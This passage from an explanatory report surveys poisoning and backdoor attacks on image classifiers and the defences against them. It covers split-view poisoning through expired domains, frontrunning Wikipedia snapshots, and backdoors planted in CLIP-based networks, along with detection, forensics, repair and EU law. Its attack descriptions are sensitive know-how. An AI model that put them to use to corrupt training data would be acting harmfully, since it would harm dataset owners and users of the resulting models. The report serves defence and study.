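| Poisoned and clean pictures lie apart in feature space | spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | the attacker designs poisons that mix with clean pictures |
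| The trigger has a limited size or shape | Neural Cleanse | the trigger is something like a hat |
| Training on poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean pictures | inverse self-paced learning | the poison has correct labels, so it also teaches something true |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | voting among many classifiers, with a proof | the task depends on rare features |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the training set | Khaddaj and colleagues' method | a natural feature is stronger |

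To define strength, let g(k) be the network's average output on pictures that have a feature when k training pictures have it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much difference one more such picture makes. A successful trigger should be strong for at least some k, because the network ignores it when k is zero and obeys it when k equals the number of poisons. If some natural feature is even stronger, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, so a defence has no reason to prefer flagging the planted one.

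They tested this on eight backdoors in CIFAR-10. For each, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the training set. After they removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in one case), accuracy on pictures with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86–87% to 83–85%.

The assumption failed at first in one test, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the pictures. Half of the poisoned pictures were enough to teach the classifier the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the pictures instead of 50% fixed this, but an owner who didn't know how many pictures were poisoned might not think to try it. All eight training sets contained a backdoor, so the tests don't show how many harmless features the method would remove from a clean set.

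Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, assume instead that the defender knows every trigger the attacker might use. The defender trains a classifier to match each picture's label even when any of these triggers is added. A stamped truck labelled "deer" makes this impossible, because the classifier must also answer "truck" for clean trucks with the same stamp added. Training therefore either produces a classifier that resists all the known triggers or fails in a way that shows the training set is corrupt. In their MNIST trials, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned pictures, as expected.

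But the theory also assumes that every clean example is labelled correctly. A truck that an annotator mislabelled by accident would also conflict with the other trucks and raise the loss. Even a defender with a complete list of triggers would learn only that some training examples conflict with others.

### Harm and intent

An experiment can show whether a group of examples does harm. The dataset owner trains networks with and without the group and compares their accuracy on each class, as well as the attack success rate if the trigger is known. The result doesn't depend on who added the examples. A network that predicts "tennis ball" whenever a ball appears has a weakness that an attacker can use, even if nobody planted it.

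A deliberate fault can also do little harm. An attacker who relabelled 500 random trucks as deer, as Jha and colleagues did for comparison with FLIP, would achieve very little.

To infer intent, an investigator has to compare how well an attack and an accident explain the data. In terms of odds,

odds of attack after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | attack) / P(data | accident).

If the data are equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 99 for an attack and finds a pattern that is 50 times as likely under an attack. The odds become 50 to 99, so the probability of an attack is about one third, which justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

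The probability of seeing the data if the fault was accidental is hard to estimate, because it depends on which accidents the investigator considers. For example, 1,499 wrong "cat" labels out of 1,500 are overwhelming evidence against symmetric noise, but they may be close to what one would expect from annotators who tend to call dogs cats. An investigator who considers only symmetric noise will therefore accuse people too readily. The data can make particular accidents implausible, but they can't rule out an accident that nobody has thought of. Evidence from outside the training set, such as upload records, can also change the odds that the fault was deliberate.

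People may also tamper with images deliberately for a purpose that many would defend, such as protecting their own photographs. Manoj and Blum give the example of Fawkes, a privacy system that by their account relies on a backdoor poisoning attack. A reliable defence against such attacks could remove that protection. The company training the network and the person in the photograph could therefore disagree about who is doing harm, even if they agree on all the facts about the altered pixels.

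## What each fault calls for in data cleaning and security

The owner of a training set usually has to act on a suspicious image before knowing which kind of fault it has. The right remedy depends on the fault, and the wrong one can discard good images or leave an attack in place.

| Fault | Remedy | Cost of the wrong remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation error | correct the label | deleting the example loses a good picture |
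| Noise or blur, subject recognisable | keep the picture and its label | deleting it can remove useful variety |
| Damage, subject unrecognisable | restore the original file, or drop the picture | relabelling it by guesswork can add a wrong label |
| Suspected poison | quarantine it, preserve the evidence, check everything from the same source | fixing only the flagged pictures leaves the others active |

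Deleting mislabelled pictures is quicker than relabelling them and often works well, as Li and colleagues found. It does the most harm when a class is small or errors are common. In Food-101N, deleting every mislabelled example would remove nearly a fifth of the pictures. Corrections should come from people, or from a network that never trained on the suspect labels, because a network that has learned a trigger may output the attacker's label as the correction.

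For a noisy picture, the owner can hide the label and ask someone what the picture shows. If the answer is right, the picture should normally stay in the training set, unless the noise mainly affects one class, because a network can use it as a shortcut. If nobody can tell what the picture shows, the best remedy is to replace it with an undamaged original. Software that sharpens or cleans up the picture can only estimate the lost detail.

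Quarantining a picture means taking it out of the training set but keeping the file, its label history and the record of where it came from. Correcting the label of a stamped truck from "deer" to "truck" makes that one example harmless, but the same source may have supplied others that no detector flagged. An owner who fixed 1,200 of the 1,500 flipped labels in Jha and colleagues' attack could still train a classifier with a working backdoor.

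Treating every flag as an attack can also waste good data. When accidents are much more common than attacks, most flagged images have accidental faults, and a careless annotator's other labels may be mostly right. It makes sense to check everything from a suspicious source, but to remove it all only if the check finds more than scattered mistakes.

### Higher accuracy, same backdoor

A cleaning tool can raise clean accuracy by removing ordinary annotation errors and still leave a backdoor working. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, confident learning raised clean accuracy by about a point, but the attack still succeeded two thirds of the time, and an owner who didn't know the trigger would see only the higher accuracy.

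Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, report an even clearer case. They planted a backdoor in networks that started from CLIP's pretrained weights, using a white patch in the bottom-right corner, then trained the networks further on a small set of clean pictures. Their score for the result is

clean accuracy × (100 − attack success rate) / 100.

A network with 95% accuracy scores 95 if it has no backdoor and 0 if the attack succeeds 100% of the time. The retrained networks averaged 0.0 because the trigger worked on practically every picture, even though their accuracy was still high.

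### Who labelled it, and would others agree?

Records of who gave each label can help identify the cause of wrong labels when the images alone cannot. Suppose 100 annotators each labelled 50 dogs, and 1,400 of the 5,000 labels are "cat". If the dogs are simply hard to recognise, most annotators should have about 14 wrong labels each. If 28 accounts labelled every dog "cat" and the other 72 made no such mistakes, the errors come from those 28 accounts, whose owners may be attackers or may have misread the instructions. Keeping the original submissions also makes it possible to detect later changes to the labels.

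A second round of labelling is another useful test if the new annotators can't see the old labels. They should disagree again on ambiguous pictures but agree on clear pictures of dogs that an attacker relabelled. The second round would also correct misclicks, but those shouldn't be concentrated in one pair of classes. An attacker who chose ambiguous pictures could pass this test.

Repeated labelling need not cost much if it covers only flagged pictures. The base payment for CIFAR-10N was three cents per ten pictures. At that rate, three new labels for each of 3,420 flagged pictures would cost about $31. However, three workers can still make the same mistake, as some did in CIFAR-10N.

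### Buying part of a web dataset for $60

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The person who made the list and someone who downloads the pictures later can therefore get different pictures from the same address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this without breaking into anything, in an attack they call split-view poisoning.

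The attacker searches the list for expired domain names, buys some, and puts new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the collection after that receives the new pictures. The table shows how exposed four of the collections were. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Collection | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
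| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Older collections generally had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000.

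To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each and logged the requests. They answered requests with an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nobody's data. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested whether so few pictures could do harm. Because the attacker can't change the captions, the researchers chose 1,000 pictures whose captions already suited the attack and replaced them in their own copy of LAION-400M, altering 0.00025% of the collection. A CLIP model trained on this copy assigned the targeted picture to the attacker's chosen class in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten target classes, but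 it is high enough to show that the threat is real.

This attack can look like an annotation error, because a caption that correctly described a truck stays the same after the attacker replaces the picture. The same mismatch occurs without malicious intent when a company buys an expired domain and answers every request with an advertisement.

A second attack, called frontrunning, targets collections built from scheduled copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism quickly, but its official copies are made on known dates and in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could have been poisoned this way, though their estimate ignores limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts. The attack matters mostly for text collections, but some image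 collections list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

Upload times help to expose frontrunning, since an edit made just before the copy and reversed soon afterwards is worth checking. Waiting before release also helps, because about 50% of the edits that editors eventually reverse are gone within five minutes, and about 90% within a day.

### What file hashes protect

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel value changes the code. If the list's maker publishes the hash of every picture, a downloader can reject any file that has changed since.

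Rejecting pictures whose hash has changed stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards many good pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new one in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original collection, had the same hash and would pass the check. The other 1.8 million had changed, often because a website had resized or recompressed them.

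A failed check is poor evidence of an attack, because 62% of the available pictures fail it. Even if every poisoned picture fails, a failure multiplies the odds of poisoning by at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6. A change of domain owner at the same time is much stronger evidence. A *perceptual* hash ignores small changes and would keep more good pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes it.

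A hash check also can't detect poison that was already in a picture when the list's maker computed the hash. Hashes protect only the data they cover, and those released with LAION-5B covered the web addresses and captions but not the pictures. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six collections published hashes of the pictures themselves, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program. An owner who stores a private copy can avoid most of the loss by hashing each picture together with its label on arrival.

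### Has anyone done this for real?

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They looked for domains that had changed owner and whose pictures had also changed. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, and it belonged to a company showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, up to 183 million pictures had changed. They checked a few thousand domains there, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

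This search covered one method of attack in two collections, and it ended years ago. None of the studies described so far documents the poisoning of an image classifier in public use. In the poisoning experiments, researchers planted the poison themselves. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it.

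### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, and the owner should save the evidence before changing anything.

1. **Save a copy.** Store the pictures, labels and source records as they arrived, with a hash of each example. Cleaning can destroy the pattern that would have revealed an attack.
2. **Check the files.** Compare published hashes, look for duplicates, and run the tests for brightness and blur. These need no training.
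3. **Score the labels twice.** Average the label margins over a training run, then compare each label with features from a network that never saw the suspect labels.
4. **Look for clues that are too easy.** Check for examples with unusually low early loss, and for faint patterns that predict the label. Label checks alone would miss most clean-label poison.
5. **Sort the suspects into groups.** Group them by class pair, annotator, domain and upload date, and view each group as a mosaic to look for anything the pictures share.
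6. **Choose the remedy.** Send ordinary label errors to new annotators, sort damaged pictures by whether people recognise them, and quarantine suspicious groups.
7. **Retrain from scratch and test.** Measure accuracy for each class on trusted pictures from another source. Add every suspected trigger to test pictures and measure attack success, then compare it with the rate for a network trained on trusted data, if there is one.

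This order is a reasonable inference from experiments on separate faults, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. The last step is the weakest, because the owner can measure attack success only for triggers that somebody has thought of.

### Tracing a failure back to the training set

Once an attack has succeeded, the owner has something that ordinary detectors lack, which is an example of the failure. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, use the misclassified picture and its wrong label to find the training examples responsible:

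1. For each training example, calculate how the weights of the network's last layer would change if the network unlearned it.
2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Make the network "forget" one cluster, by training it to give every class equal probability on those pictures while still fitting the rest.
4. Show the network the misclassified picture again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, the forgotten cluster was innocent and drops out of the search.
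5. Split what remains, and repeat until no more clusters drop out.

In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Making the model forget a clean cluster reduced the loss to 0.02 (98%), while making it forget a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91 (0.1%).

The table compares the method with older detectors. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

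| Attack | Older detector | Result | *Poison Forensics* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | spectral signatures | 95.3 / 92.4 | 99.5 / 98.9 |
| Glasses as the trigger, face photographs | spectral signatures | 43.2 / 67.4 | 99.5 / 97.1 |
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | Deep k-NN | 36.1 / 74.3 | 98.4 / 96.8 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Deep k-NN | 49.3 / 53.9 | 99.7 / 96.8 |

These are excellent results, although the comparison favours *Poison Forensics* because it starts from a known failure. The backdoor tests also poisoned 10% of the training set, far more than many attacks need. The search took 11 minutes for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and three and a half hours for a collection of 2.6 million faces. Removing the poisons it missed in the glasses attack lowered attack success by only 0.08%. When Shan and colleagues designed attacks to evade the method, precision stayed at about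 94% or higher, and most of the evasion techniques also weakened the attack.

The method can also help decide whether poisoning caused a failure. With an ordinary mistake, or an evasion attack on the finished network, forgetting either cluster should affect the wrong answer, so neither cluster can be ruled out. Shan and colleagues tested hundreds of such failures and had no false alarms, but they apparently didn't test failures caused by a batch of annotation errors. If an annotator labelled a folder of trucks "deer", the method would probably trace a misclassified truck to that folder, just as it would trace an attack.

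Even when precision is high, some flagged pictures are clean. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this would be about 25 of the roughly 5,000 flagged, so a single flagged picture is not enough to accuse its supplier. An attacker could also craft a failure that would be traced to someone else's data. Shan and colleagues therefore want reliable source records and a human decision before anyone assigns blame.

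Later work extends tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia et al. trace a misclassified input back to the participants behind the attack rather than to individual pictures. They report accurate results on five datasets.

### Repairing a network without its training data

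If the training set is no longer available, the owner can't trace anything or retrain on a cleaned version. The method that Mozafari and colleagues published in November 2025, CUTS, tries to repair the network directly. The owner deliberately makes the fault worse, measures how the weights change, and then moves them the other way:

repaired weights = current weights − α × (weights after more bad training − current weights).

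The repair first trains the model further on a small set of new pictures with the same kind of fault, such as random labels or a stamped trigger. It then takes each weight from before this extra training and subtracts α times the change the training caused. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.58 and α is 1.5, the repaired weight is 0.50 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.38.

The table shows its effect on accuracy (in percent) under label noise. The fourth column shows the results of further training on the same small set with correct labels.

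| Network and data | Before | CUTS | Correct labels | Network trained without the wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 51.9 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 98.4 |
| ResNet-18 from scratch, CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 60.0 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 87.4 |
| DINOv3, Clothing1M | 66.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | – |

CUTS works well on CLIP but recovers little of the lost accuracy in the network trained from scratch. With 10% noise on CIFAR-100, it lowered such a network's accuracy from 61.0% to 60.2%. A small set of correct labels did better than CUTS in all three rows, so CUTS is mainly useful when correct labels are hard to get.

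For backdoors, by contrast, CUTS did far better than further training on clean pictures. On the combined score for CLIP networks, CUTS averaged 90.3, compared with 0.0 for further training and 94.5 for networks that never saw the poison. The gap of about four points between CUTS and the unpoisoned networks includes both lost accuracy and whatever remains of the backdoor. To get this result, the owner must know the trigger well enough to stamp it on new pictures. Mozafari and colleagues tested only label noise and patch triggers, so CUTS has not been shown to work against damaged pictures, targeted attacks, clean-label poison or backdoors made only of wrong labels.

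### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act deals with accidental errors and poisoning in separate articles, both of which cover "high-risk" systems, such as remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists developers' duties in managing data, including its origin, annotation, labelling and cleaning. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). An explanatory passage in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* applies the same standard to labels.

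Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The article has a separate provision for resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which could include a failing camera. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

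A developer can act on wrong labels without knowing whether they were deliberate. An unexplained batch of them is a data error under Article 10 whoever caused it, and if there are signs of tampering, Article 15 applies too. Records of where the data came from help with both. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has a narrower purpose, and doesn't impose legal duties or set a standard for honest labelling mistakes.

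Neither EU article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but developers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
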